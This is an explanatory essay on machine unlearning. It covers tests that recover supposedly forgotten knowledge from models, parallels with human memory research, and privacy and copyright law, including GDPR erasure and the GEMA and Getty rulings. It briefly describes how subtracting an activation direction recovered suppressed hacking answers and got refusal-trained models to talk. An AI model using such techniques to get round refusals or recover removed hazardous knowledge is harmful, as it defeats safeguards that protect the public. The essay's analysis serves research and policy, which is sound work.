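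In a similar experiment, Anthropic studied models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. Questions about hacking shifted these models' activations in one overall direction. When Anthropic removed that shift, the right answer ranked first for 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent, 新智元 reports. In several models, Anthropic also returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some right answers ranked first again. The first result is stronger evidence that the information was still there, because removing a shift only takes something away. Restoring neurons copies something from the original model, which might include part of the answer.

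### Models that never learned

All these tests are easier to interpret when the results are compared with those from a model that never had the information. Yong and colleagues made this comparison for relearning. They trained each model repeatedly on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes, or epochs, until it recognised at least 90 per cent of new pictures of that class. POUR-D is a method designed to change a model's internal representations as well as its answers.

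| Model | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Even most of the retrained models recovered, since features learned from other classes carry over. Their row provides a baseline for judging a recovery after 30 epochs. Against that baseline, Selective Synaptic Dampening and POUR-D clearly left some information behind, since their models recovered sooner and forgot less about the other classes in the process. SCRUB's fast recovery is weak evidence of remaining information, because its models ended up unable to recognise any other class. A model that puts every picture in the forgotten class would get the same result. With three runs per method,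 the exact figures are uncertain, but the ranges don't overlap.

A developer can also release a model that was never taught the unwanted material, by filtering it out of the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. As in Yong and colleagues' first row, someone has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, whereas a suppressed model may still contain it and recover it easily.

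Filtering has to happen before anyone complains, so it suits a topic that the developer can name in advance, such as the enhancement of viruses, better than a false claim about one man. It also requires finding every relevant text, which is difficult, and it doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in a prompt.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) proposes a way to remove unwanted knowledge that a model has already learned. The developer first suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary method such as RMU. A new model, the student, is then trained from random weights to match the next-token probabilities of the suppressed model, its teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher still has *z* = 2 but *w* = 0, so the accusation never affects its outputs. The student is trained only on those outputs, so nothing in its training pushes it to develop its own *z*. The paper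 tests this by comparing how fast the knowledge is relearned by the suppressed model, the student, and a model trained on filtered data, which serves as the gold standard.

The student in these experiments trained on the same data as the original model and for as many steps, so distillation still required a full training run. Its advantage over retraining is that nobody has to find the unwanted texts.

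Distillation passes on whatever the teacher still expresses. Suppose the suppressed model no longer mentions fraud but still rates Dorian a poor credit risk with a probability of 0.70. If the training texts bring out that rating, the student will learn it as a fact about him. A relearning test would then find no trace of the accusation behind the rating, because the student never learned it, but Dorian would still be refused the loan.

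## How retention in networks differs from human memory

People can also keep a judgement after forgetting the information behind it. Suppose a loan officer read an article that accused Dorian of fraud. Ten years later she can't recall the article or the accusation, but she still thinks of him as a bad risk. Her brain may have lost the accusation and kept only this impression, or it may still store the accusation but she can't retrieve it.

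The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* describes three main kinds of human memory. Episodic memory concerns events in a person's own past, such as giving a talk in Budapest. Semantic memory concerns facts, such as that Budapest is the capital of Hungary, and procedural memory concerns skills, such as riding a bicycle. Knowing about an event in one's own past isn't enough for episodic memory, because someone may know that he visited the CN Tower as a child only because his parents told him.

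### Remembering as a causal chain

Modern debate about episodic memory starts from a 1966 paper by the philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher. Their *causal theory*, as Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory*, summarise it, holds that a person remembers an event if and only if:

1. he now represents the event;
2. he experienced it when it happened;
3. his experience caused his present representation by way of a *memory trace*, a lasting state that the experience left in him.

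Michaelian and Robins illustrate the third condition with a man named Roger, who goes to a magic show and later loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he then makes up a story that happens to match the show in every detail, he isn't remembering, because the show played no part in producing the story. Suppose instead that Roger had told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane now tells him about it. The show helped cause Roger's new idea of it, but only through Lane's memory, so Roger has relearned what happened without remembering it.

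Under the theory, a person can need a great deal of prompting and still remember, as long as the trace also contributes. The same is true of an unlearned model that needs a long prompt, as long as its weights contribute to the answer.

People can remember something without realising it. *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces* (De Brigard, 2020) discusses Martin and Deutscher's example of a painter who thinks he has invented a landscape, but whose parents recognise it as the view from a house where the family lived many years ago. The only reasonable explanation is that he is painting something he once saw. Similarly, the forum posts may have shaped a model's short story about a crooked gardener named Dorian, even though the story is fiction.

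Norman Malcolm, a follower of Wittgenstein, denied that memory requires traces. If someone asks how you know that a boat capsized last week, you can answer that you saw it happen, without mentioning any process in your brain. De Brigard replies that explanations without traces leave too much unexplained, even if a past event could somehow act directly on the present. For example, the capsizing alone can't explain why a witness could describe it before a head injury but not afterwards, because the injury didn't change what happened to the boat.

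A training document can affect a neural network's later answers only through the weights, so this argument is unnecessary for networks. But that doesn't mean each document leaves a separate trace.

### Traces with many causes

Martin and Deutscher compared a memory trace to the groove in a record. Their theory needs each trace to be distinct, since otherwise there would be no fact about which experience a person is remembering. Sarah Robins objects that many supporters of the theory now describe traces in a way that rules this out. They think that memories are *distributed* over the strengths of many connections in the brain, and that each connection serves many memories. Michaelian and Robins explain that many experiences have therefore shaped the same connections, so the tendency to think of certain things together doesn't come from any single event.

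The objection describes language models well. If a single connection between "Dorian" and "fraud" grew by 0.05 with every post and by 0.15 with every article, twelve posts and two articles would raise it from 0 to 0.90. Eighteen posts alone would do the same, so an inspector who sees only the 0.90 can't work out which texts produced it. Real training makes this even harder, because the effect of each text depends on all the earlier ones.

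Langland-Hassan, in *Propping up the Causal Theory*, accepts that one trace can have many causes and revises the causal theory to accommodate this. He contrasts two pictures of memory. In the replay picture, the mind stores a recording of each event and plays it back. If Lucy plays the recording of her eighth birthday party, she is remembering that party, even if she thinks it was her sixth. In the prop picture, traces are like a theatre's furniture, which the company reuses in many scenes, so the traces Lucy uses don't settle which party she is remembering.

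His revised theory treats remembering as similar to inference, in that it combines these props with other information and cues. A memory can then depend on a past event in more than one way. Because a trace no longer identifies the event by itself, the theory needs a further condition, such as what the person intends to recall.

In the replay picture, a language model remembers almost none of its training documents, because it has no separate recording of each. The closest thing to a recording is a passage it has memorised word for word, and several copies of the passage may have contributed to that. The prop picture fits better, because the same weights could help produce an accusation, a credit rating and a short story. But a model asked about Dorian's past has no obvious intention to recall one post rather than another, so there may be no answer to which post it is remembering.

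Data removal is possible even if the posts left no separate trace in the network, because a company can retrain without them and measure the difference they made. The number of posts removed together still matters, because deleting one among many similar ones may change almost nothing, and each post would then appear to have little effect.

Some philosophers think that the causal theory needs less revision. In *Distributed traces and the causal theory of constructive memory*, Sutton and O'Brien argue that a distributed trace can still have content and that the theory can accommodate it. Andonovski defends separate traces in *Engrams as Mental Files*. He compares an *engram*, the physical trace of a memory, to a file that stays the same file when its contents change. He suggests that the hippocampus, which helps form memories, keeps a stable index for each event, and that this index points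 to details distributed across the cortex. If he is right, a brain has an index that the weights of an ordinary language model lack, because no step in training creates an entry for each document.

Other philosophers reject the causal condition. In Michaelian's *simulation theory*, remembering is a form of imagining, and a person remembers when a reliable mental system constructs an accurate picture of an event from her past. People construct memories from many sources, and the original event may supply most of the content, a little of it, or none. Since the same process may produce the memory in every case, Michaelian and Robins conclude that a causal link to the event doesn't distinguish real memories from apparent ones.

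This conclusion seems too quick, since two products of the same process can have different histories, and people sometimes care about the history. Langland-Hassan describes someone who accurately pictures his own heart surgery, but only because the surgeon described it to him. Most people would not call that remembering. Michaelian now accepts that his theory should not distinguish remembering from relearning.

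A language model also uses the same process to repeat what it has read and to make things up. The encyclopedia describes Robins's classification of memory errors, in which *misremembering* combines retained information with mistakes, while *confabulation* retains nothing from the event. The invented murders in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case look like confabulation. The accusation against Dorian fits neither description, because the model may have retained exactly what the forum users wrote, which was false. Simulation theory is a reasonable guide for someone who cares only about what a model can produce, but it cannot account for the complaint that a company used particular documents without permission.

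### Lost, or only out of reach

Forgetting can mean that information is gone or that a person can't retrieve it for now. *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond* (Sha, Pereira Nunes and Haller, 2024) finds this distinction in both philosophy and psychology. Some psychologists give each memory a storage strength and a retrieval strength, and regard forgetting as a loss of retrieval strength.

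The best evidence that a memory can survive when an animal no longer shows it comes from mice. Ryan's *Where is the engram* describes the conclusions of experiments that he and four colleagues published in 2015. They injected genetically modified mice with a virus so that cells in part of the hippocampus that were active during an experience would later respond to blue light. They gave the mice electric shocks in a box. Immediately afterwards, they gave some of the mice anisomycin, a drug that blocks the production of proteins needed to stabilise a new memory, and gave the rest salt water.

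1. After one day, the team returned the mice to the box. Those given salt water froze in fear, while the drugged mice froze much less.
2. After two days, the team put them in a different box. Neither group froze until the blue light came on, and then both groups froze about equally.
3. After three days, the drugged mice were back in the first box and again froze less than the others.

The light had no such effect on mice that had never received a shock. It also failed when the team had disrupted the hippocampus during the shocks, which prevented the memory from forming properly. These controls, which correspond to a model that never learned the material, show that the light didn't create the fear by itself.

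The team then looked for what the amnesic mice had kept. In mice with normal memories, the cells active during the experience had stronger connections than their neighbours and more of the tiny spines that receive signals. The drugged mice showed neither difference. But in both groups, the cells active during the experience in one region connected preferentially to those active during it in the next region. The researchers propose that this pattern of connections stores the memory, and that the extra strength lets ordinary cues retrieve it.

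Freezing is a crude measure, because a mouse that had retained only a general fear might freeze as much as one that remembered a particular box. A further experiment makes it less likely that only a general fear remained. The team marked the cells that responded to a harmless box and gave the mice the drug. They later used light to activate those cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The mice then froze in the harmless box but not in another one, so the trace must have kept some information about the place.

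Ordinary forgetting can be reversible too. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports an experiment on mice that received shocks at 17 days old, an age from which mice normally keep no lasting memories. At 63 days old, the mice froze when light was aimed at the cells that had been active during the shocks. *A short-term memory trace persists for days in the mouse hippocampus* describes a weaker memory of where an object had been, which mice could no longer retrieve after a day. With light, they again paid more attention to the object that had moved.

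Ryan thinks many patients with amnesia have probably lost access to memories that are still in their brains. Gisquet-Verrier (2022), in *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?*, discusses Ryan and Paul Frankland's broader proposal that everyday forgetting also comes from weaker connections that make a trace harder to reach. *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* applies the idea to early Alzheimer's disease, but warns that the light used to reactivate the trace also changes the activity of cells outside it, so reactivation can't fully explain the improvement.

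Some forgetting does seem to change what the brain stores. According to studies listed in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, the growth of new neurons in mice gradually makes memory traces less specific, so a trace can survive but keep only the gist of a precise memory. When researchers prevented this growth, the memories stayed precise.

Experiments on unlearned models and amnesic mice follow the same logic. In both cases the information no longer affects behaviour, a small intervention brings it back, and a control that never had the information shows that the intervention didn't supply it. A model in which one weight blocks an otherwise intact accusation is an example.

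The mechanisms are very different. The drug had to act soon after the shocks and caused no amnesia when the team gave it a day later, but developers usually apply unlearning after training has finished. Ryan's team also marked the relevant cells during the experience. Developers don't mark the weights that change when a model trains on a post about Dorian, and marking them would help little because nearly every other document changes the same weights. Finding out how often unlearning leaves information behind therefore requires tests on models rather than mice.

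### Savings in relearning

The idea behind relearning tests is older than computers. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned them again. He measured what he had retained by the effort he saved:

Savings = (effort at first − effort to relearn) / effort at first

If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 8/20, or 40 per cent. Ebbinghaus saved about 58 per cent after 20 minutes, 44 per cent after an hour and 21 per cent after a month. These figures form the forgetting curve, which falls steeply at first and then levels out. Someone can show savings on a list even if he can't recall a single syllable of it, so failure to recall doesn't prove that the memory is completely gone.

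The same formula works for networks if the effort of first learning is replaced by the effort needed by a model that never learned the material. In the image experiments by Yong and colleagues, retrained models needed about 46 passes over five pictures to learn the forgotten class, while models treated with Selective Synaptic Dampening needed about 30, a saving of roughly 35 per cent. As in Ebbinghaus's work, faster learning is evidence that something was left over from before.

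The network experiment has a better baseline, however, because a second network can be trained in the same way without the data in question. Ebbinghaus could compare himself only with his earlier self, who had less practice at memorising syllables.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

The loan officer still distrusts Dorian but no longer remembers why. Philosophers call this *forgotten evidence*. It is normal, since few people could say where they learned that Budapest is the capital of Hungary.

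The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people are usually right to keep such beliefs. Richard Feldman (1989) summarises the argument in a review of the book. Under what Harman calls a *foundations theory*, people have to keep track of their original reasons and give up any belief for which they no longer have an adequate one. But people can't remember most of their reasons, and they shouldn't try, because it would clutter their minds with information they don't need. Under the theory, they would therefore have to abandon most of what they believe, which is absurd. Harman prefers a *coherence theory*, under which people should give up a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it were bad.

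In this theory, the loan officer may go on distrusting Dorian until someone tells her that the distrust came from a false article and she recognises that it had no other basis. Harman also holds that people should not give up a belief that they could immediately and rationally get back. If she still believed the other article, there would be no point in dropping the accusation because the first was false.

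Feldman objects that Harman has overlooked a third possibility, which is that people who lose their original reason for a belief often gain a new one. Feldman no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently. That was a good enough reason to keep the belief. But if he believed that next Sunday would be sunny, without a forecast or any record of being right about such things, the belief would be unjustified.

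Feldman's test suggests treating some of a model's claims differently from others. A company can measure how often the model is right about heads of government, and a good score gives users some reason to trust its next answer on that subject. The company probably has no such score for accusations against little-known gardeners like Dorian. A user who knew this would have little reason to believe what the model said about him, even without knowing that the posts were false.

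Another problem is that Harman's argument relies on human limits. *Harman's Hardness Arguments* (Millgram, 1991) describes its general form as the claim that one of two methods of revising beliefs is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. A company that trains a model has different limits, because it can keep its training data and the source of every document without cluttering anyone's mind. Working out which documents support a given answer is still very difficult, but that doesn't make the answer reasonable.

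Psychologists use the term *belief perseverance* for people's tendency to keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was worthless. In 1975 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students that they had got 24 out of 25 right, and others that they had got only 10 right. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance. Students who had been given the high score still rated their own ability higher than students who had been given the low score did.

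If foundations theories are as absurd as Harman claims, this behaviour may be rational. *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the more intuitive view that it is irrational, and explains such cases differently. The intuitive view seems right for the students, who had just heard why their scores meant nothing. The loan officer has more of an excuse if nobody has told her where her impression came from.

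People can also keep relying on retracted information about events, not just about their own abilities, an effect called *continued influence*. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less when the reports offered another cause.

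The average effect appears to be small. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in 2020 and found that, after corrections, the false information still had a correlation of 0.05 with people's later beliefs, where zero would mean the corrections had completely removed its effect. Corrections worked less well when people had encountered the false claim repeatedly or when the correction came much later. The effect could also be larger in particular settings, and even a small bias in a lender's judgement could lead them to refuse Dorian a loan.

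People can also forget the correction and keep the claim. Sha and colleagues mention the point from epistemology that forgetting removes evidence against a belief as well as evidence for it. A loan officer who read that a court had cleared Dorian might forget that before forgetting the accusation.

Edited models show a superficially similar pattern. The small model that Hase and colleagues edited kept an old answer after they changed the fact it depended on, but the model had a separate basis for that answer and reasoned badly. Ross's students, by contrast, could understand that their scores were fake and what followed from that. The term "belief perseverance" describes the outcome in both cases but doesn't explain it. The warehouse experiment suggests testing whether a correction works better on models when it also explains how the false claim arose, as an admission by the forum users would.

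### People and networks compared

A person who remembers reading an accusation may be able to say where she was at the time. A model's weights contain no such record, only the combined result of all the training steps. A model may write that it read about Dorian on a forum, but it could write this because an article mentioned the forum, or because people often answer such questions that way. "The model remembers the post" is therefore a figure of speech, unless it means that the model can reproduce the post's words. A model's ability to describe the posts is not a reliable test of whether they have been removed, because the posts can influence a model that can't describe them, and a model retrained without them may still describe them if the articles do.

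People are better than models at knowing where their information came from, though they often get it wrong. According to the encyclopedia, they judge the source of a memory partly by its qualities. Memories of real experiences tend to have more detail, while memories of imagined ones tend to include traces of the mental effort of imagining. A model can learn that some kinds of source deserve more trust, but that doesn't let it trace its own answer to the documents behind it. This difference matters most for belief removal. A loan officer who knows that an accusation came from an anonymous forum can discount it when she learns that the forum was unreliable. A model with no link between the accusation and the forum may not discount it when given the same news.

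Human memories fade, and recalling a memory can make it open to change. In Ryan's experiments, mice that received anisomycin after being reminded of the shocks became amnesic for them. Weights don't fade, so a copy of the model on a disk will give the accusation the same probability in ten years, and answering a question about Dorian doesn't alter the weights. Networks can lose old abilities when developers train them on something new, which Sha and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, but that loss comes from the training rather than the passage of time. Dorian's neighbours may gradually forget the rumour, but somebody has to act to remove it from a model, and output suppression has to keep working for as long as anyone uses the weights.

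What a person or a network can retrieve depends on how someone asks. A person may fail to recall a name at work and remember it at home. A model that Xiang and colleagues had taught facts in English gave far fewer right answers in German. So in both cases, one failed answer is weak evidence that the information is gone. But a tester can examine a model far more thoroughly than a person. She can ask it a thousand versions of a question and return it to the same starting state each time, while a person would remember the earlier versions and might try to be consistent. Tests of belief removal should use this advantage.

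A model's silence is harder to compare with a person's. A person keeping a secret knows it, decides not to tell, and can change her mind, and others may hold her responsible for that choice. A model that declines to discuss Dorian may do so because training made a refusal the most probable reply to that kind of question. The refusal alone doesn't show that the model made anything like a decision, or even that it has the information, since the same training can produce refusals about people who never appeared in its training data. The resemblance to a person withholding something is often only in the word, so output suppression doesn't warrant the trust we place in a discreet person. Xiang and colleagues got models trained to refuse to talk anyway by doing something similar to subtracting a pattern from brain activity, which nobody can do to a discreet person.

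For data removal, the most important difference is that engineers can copy, restore and retrain a model. They can return to weights saved before the model was trained on the posts, or train a new model without the posts and compare it with the original. The standard for data removal has no practical equivalent for people, because nobody can do this with the loan officer to find out exactly how she would have judged Dorian if she had never seen the article.

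Copying also makes removal harder to complete. If the loan officer forgets the accusation, no copy of her still believes it. But anyone who downloaded the model before the company retrained it still has the old weights, and nothing the company does to its own copy will change what those weights encode about Dorian.

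## What privacy, copyright and safety claims require

Dorian wants the accusation gone from a company's language model. The newspaper that repeated the accusation might object that the model recites its article, and a government might object that the model explains how to make a nerve agent. The company could promise "unlearning" to all three, but they need different things. Legislators wrote most of the relevant laws with records, books and search results in mind.

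### Removal, suppression and the law

Bogen and colleagues divide unlearning methods into *removal*, which takes examples out of the training data, and *suppression*, which makes certain outputs less likely. They argue that neither exactly matches what laws require.

If a law requires a company to delete a record from its training data, blocking answers doesn't comply, because the record may still influence the model. Removing the record, however, doesn't guarantee anything about the model's outputs. A model trained without a particular phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like and could produce that one by chance. If a user types all but the last four digits, a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

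An image generator can be much more likely than a text generator to produce something close to a copyrighted work that was not in its training data. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Some of these were people's own photographs that showed Mickey Mouse, so the prompt "Mickey Mouse" can still produce a picture that a court might find too similar to the original.

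A model can sometimes be used to infer private facts about a person whose records were never in its training data, which leaves no records of hers to remove. If the model was trained on the records of many similar patients, someone who types in her age, address and other public details might get a good guess about her health. Bogen and colleagues add that unlearning can't control what people do with a model's answers, and that it often damages knowledge nobody meant to remove.

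Suppression also requires the company to keep what it wants to hide. A filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if it can recognise him. Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate pictures so that it could detect copies that others had posted without consent. Dorian's filter would need his name and some description of the accusation. Even if the company removed the data perfectly, it might have to keep a record of the twelve posts to avoid collecting them again for its next model.

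Bogen and colleagues suspect that many people who ask for unlearning mainly care about outputs, and suggest that courts and regulators ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. Focusing on outputs seems right when a model recites a lyric or leaks an address. It fits Dorian's loan application less well, because a lender can refuse him without anyone seeing the accusation.

### The right to erasure

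Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can require an organisation to erase her personal data on several grounds, including that she has withdrawn her consent, that she has objected to a use the organisation has no overriding reason to continue, or that the organisation has used the data unlawfully. This right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, some research and legal claims. Because the accusation against Dorian is false, he could also rely on the GDPR's accuracy rules, which entitle people to have wrong data about them corrected.

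The organisation normally has one month to act, and can take two more if the request is complex. Bogen and colleagues mention a Californian limit of 45 days, extendable to 90. Few companies could retrain a large model for each request in that time, but a company could collect requests and apply them all in its next training run.

The posts in the company's training dataset are about a named man, so they are clearly personal data, and deleting them is ordinary record-keeping. Deciding which other files to delete is harder. Bogen and colleagues ask whether someone who wants her pictures removed can also insist on removing family photographs that show other people, or street scenes with her in the background. The two articles raise the same problem if they also report on other people. A newspaper can often rely on freedom of expression to keep such an article online, but an AI company can't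 necessarily rely on it to keep training on the article.

Whether Article 17 covers the model as well depends on whether its weights hold personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights do not, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the statistical relations between them. On this view, storing a model isn't storing personal data, and people can demand erasure or correction of a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not of the model itself.

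Under Hamburg's view, Dorian could still have the posts deleted from the dataset and the accusation suppressed in the chatbot's answers. He could also challenge the credit rating, since it is an output about an identifiable person. But he couldn't demand that the company retrain the model, even if it had used the posts unlawfully.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reached a different conclusion that December in its Opinion 28/2024, saying that the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data of people in the training set, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can order a company that developed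 its model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, in serious cases, the whole dataset or the model.

A model that has a 0.90 probability of calling Dorian a fraudster when someone types his name clearly fails this test. He could then argue that his right to erasure covers the weights, and the company would have to change them or show why it does not have to.

The Board's test also differs from the researchers' standard for data removal. Retraining without the posts fully meets that standard, but it leaves the accusation with a probability of 0.40, which is too high to count as insignificant. A model could also pass the Board's test while differing greatly from a retrained one, if a company lowered the probability so far that no reasonable effort would recover the accusation.

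The tests researchers use to recover forgotten information could therefore become legal evidence. For a chatbot available only through a website, the means reasonably likely to be used include rewording the question. If anyone can download the model's weights, those means may also include a little further training.

Hamburg's argument from tokens seems too broad. It would also wrongly imply that a compressed music file doesn't contain the song, because the file holds only numbers from which a program can reconstruct the sound. But the argument fits most people named in the training data, since a model usually retains nothing recoverable about them. The Board's test can treat these people differently from Dorian. The Board's opinion is also more recent and represents regulators across the EU, although it doesn't bind the courts.

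Neither view fully addresses the credit rating, since a model could pass the Board's test and still give Dorian a bad rating. He would have to find out about the rating and then challenge it as an inaccurate output. Californian regulators come closer to addressing his problem, according to Bogen and colleagues, because they treat inferences about a consumer as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile.

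Suppression has a precedent in European privacy law. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google had to remove links about a person from its results in EU member states, but not worldwide. The pages themselves could stay online. Bogen and colleagues think output suppression most closely resembles this. The comparison is imperfect, because a search engine links to pages that others publish, whereas the company trained its model on its own copy of the posts.

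Bogen and colleagues also note that some complaints are only about consent. If Dorian objected simply because nobody asked him before using the posts, removing them might be enough. A filter would then be irrelevant, and so would anything the model could still infer about him from data the company had a right to use.

### Do a model's weights contain a copy?

Copyright law raises a similar question about weights. In November 2025 two European courts answered it differently within a week.

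The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, in its case against OpenAI. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of well-known German songwriters, and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. The court found that both the model and its outputs infringed copyright, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*. The court ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later.

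EU law lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data for patterns, unless the rightsholder has opted out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports the court's ruling that the German version of this exception does not cover memorisation. The distinction is reasonable, because a company may need to copy a song to analyse it but doesn't need a model that can recite it.

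A week earlier, the High Court of England and Wales had ruled on a claim by the photograph agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge held that it was not. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* reports her finding that the weights of each version had never contained or stored an infringing copy.

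The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court had evidence that simple questions produced the lyrics almost word for word. The English court had to decide whether a model that stores no pictures becomes a copy because its training involved copies. It might have answered differently with different evidence of memorisation. The two courts also applied different laws. But they seem to disagree about how much it matters that weights are statistical. The Munich court treated a model as containing a song if users could easily get the song out of it, regardless of the form in which it was stored.

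AI companies often reply that a model is too small to contain its training data. When GEMA later sued the music generator Suno, the company argued that its model's parameters held only learned patterns and couldn't store even 1 per cent of the data. Conventus Law reports that the court still largely sided with GEMA. The court held that a model memorises a work when its parameters contain at least part of the work's content, beyond the patterns a model normally extracts, even if the copy is inexact.

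The argument about size fails because a model far too small to hold the whole web can still have plenty of room for nine songs. If each song's lyrics have 1,500 characters and each character takes 8 bits, the nine lyrics take up 108,000 bits. Morris and colleagues estimated that a model can store 3.6 bits per weight, so the lyrics would fit in the equivalent of 30,000 weights, out of many billions.

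Suno's better argument was that the user was responsible for the resemblance, since GEMA had obtained its examples with 338 prompts that contained the full lyrics. Tests of unlearning face the same difficulty, because a long enough prompt can supply what the model appears to remember. But the case against Suno was about melodies, which the lyrics in the prompts didn't supply.

None of these disputes is over. The European Audiovisual Observatory stresses that the first Munich ruling concerned only the nine lyrics and was not final, and the Swiss law firm MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was taking its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

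The first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice is the Hungarian publisher Like Company's claim against Google. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice doesn't bind the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. The court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises it. He thinks the court should not rule on training, because there is no evidence that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. If the court does rule on training, he thinks the exception for text and data mining generally permits it.

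In the longer *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) treats the trained model as one of these hypothetical matters and warns that some of his views on them are provisional. If the judges follow him, their ruling will not decide whether weights can contain a copy.

His advice focuses on articles that a chatbot retrieves from the web while answering. The answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got around a paywall to reach the article. The provider would be responsible if this is part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Those measures would have to restrict what the chatbot retrieves or says. Unlearning wouldn't help, because the chatbot gets the article from the web and not from its training.

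### What a copyright claim should remove

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will take a functional approach and hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can extract the work in a straightforward way. Lemley has represented AI companies in several such cases, though he had no clients when the paper appeared. Lemley and Cooper don't much like the result they predict and suggest changing the law.

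One difficulty is that "straightforward" has no natural cutoff. Suppose a prompt has a one in a thousand chance of producing a protected passage. Someone who tries it once will almost certainly not see the passage, but someone who tries it a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If the chance were one in a million, a thousand tries would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of producing it.

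Under this approach, a company could train a model to suppress a song's lyrics until they were very hard to extract, and the model might then no longer legally count as a copy, even if a little further training would bring the lyrics back. That is tolerable when the company keeps the weights private. If it publishes them, other people can do that training, and a court would have to decide whether recovering the lyrics this way counts as straightforward.

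*Lost in (incidental) memorization* similarly argues that a copy exists only if someone can perceive it through normal use of the medium. Under this test, a song that only a determined specialist could extract from a model would not count as a copy. Infringement would also depend on what counts as normal use, which changes as people find new uses for a model.

Whichever test applies, copyright protects the way a work expresses something, not its facts or ideas. Szpunar says the same of press publishers' right. The newspaper could therefore stop the model from reciting its article about Dorian, but couldn't use copyright to stop it from stating in other words what the article reported. A model that never again reproduces a sentence of the article can therefore satisfy the newspaper's copyright claim and still call Dorian a fraudster.

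A method that makes a model unable to answer any question about the Harry Potter books thus removes much more than copyright requires. The law also permits some uses of the books' wording, such as quotation in criticism and parody, and Bogen and colleagues point out that no unlearning method can tell these from infringement. They add that courts judge whether two works are too similar case by case, without a formula that a program could apply. A developer might have to make a model worse at drawing mice in general to prevent every cartoon that looks too much like Mickey Mouse.

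Some copyright owners object to the training itself. If a court agrees, a filter would not resolve the complaint, and the natural target is data removal. American law also allows courts to order the destruction of infringing articles, which could include a whole model. A company facing such an order would have a strong reason to offer unlearning as a milder remedy.

Bogen and colleagues reject two arguments that use retraining as evidence of whether an artist's work caused a model to produce a picture. In the first, the company argues that her work did not cause it, because a model trained without her work produced the same picture. They call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because other copies and imitations of her work may remain in the training data. They also reject the artist's argument that her work must have caused the picture if retraining without it changes the result, because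 two models trained on identical data can give different results. A court could deal with this second problem by comparing many models trained with her work to many trained without it, but this would be very expensive. More retraining would not solve the first problem, because each new model would learn from the same remaining copies.

The Munich court also rejected GEMA's claim that the chatbot had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. According to MME, the court didn't consider the alterations a serious interference with the songwriters' public and professional lives. The ruling gives Dorian little reason for pessimism, because a false accusation of fraud is much more serious than altered lyrics.

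### Dangerous knowledge has no list of owners

When the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon, the aim is to reduce harm rather than to withdraw anyone's record, and a list of documents is usually a poor way to describe that aim. Bogen and colleagues accept that a few items are dangerous enough in themselves to remove, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But much of what makes a model dangerous is spread across texts that are individually harmless. A student could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and removing high-school chemistry would ruin the model for everyone else.

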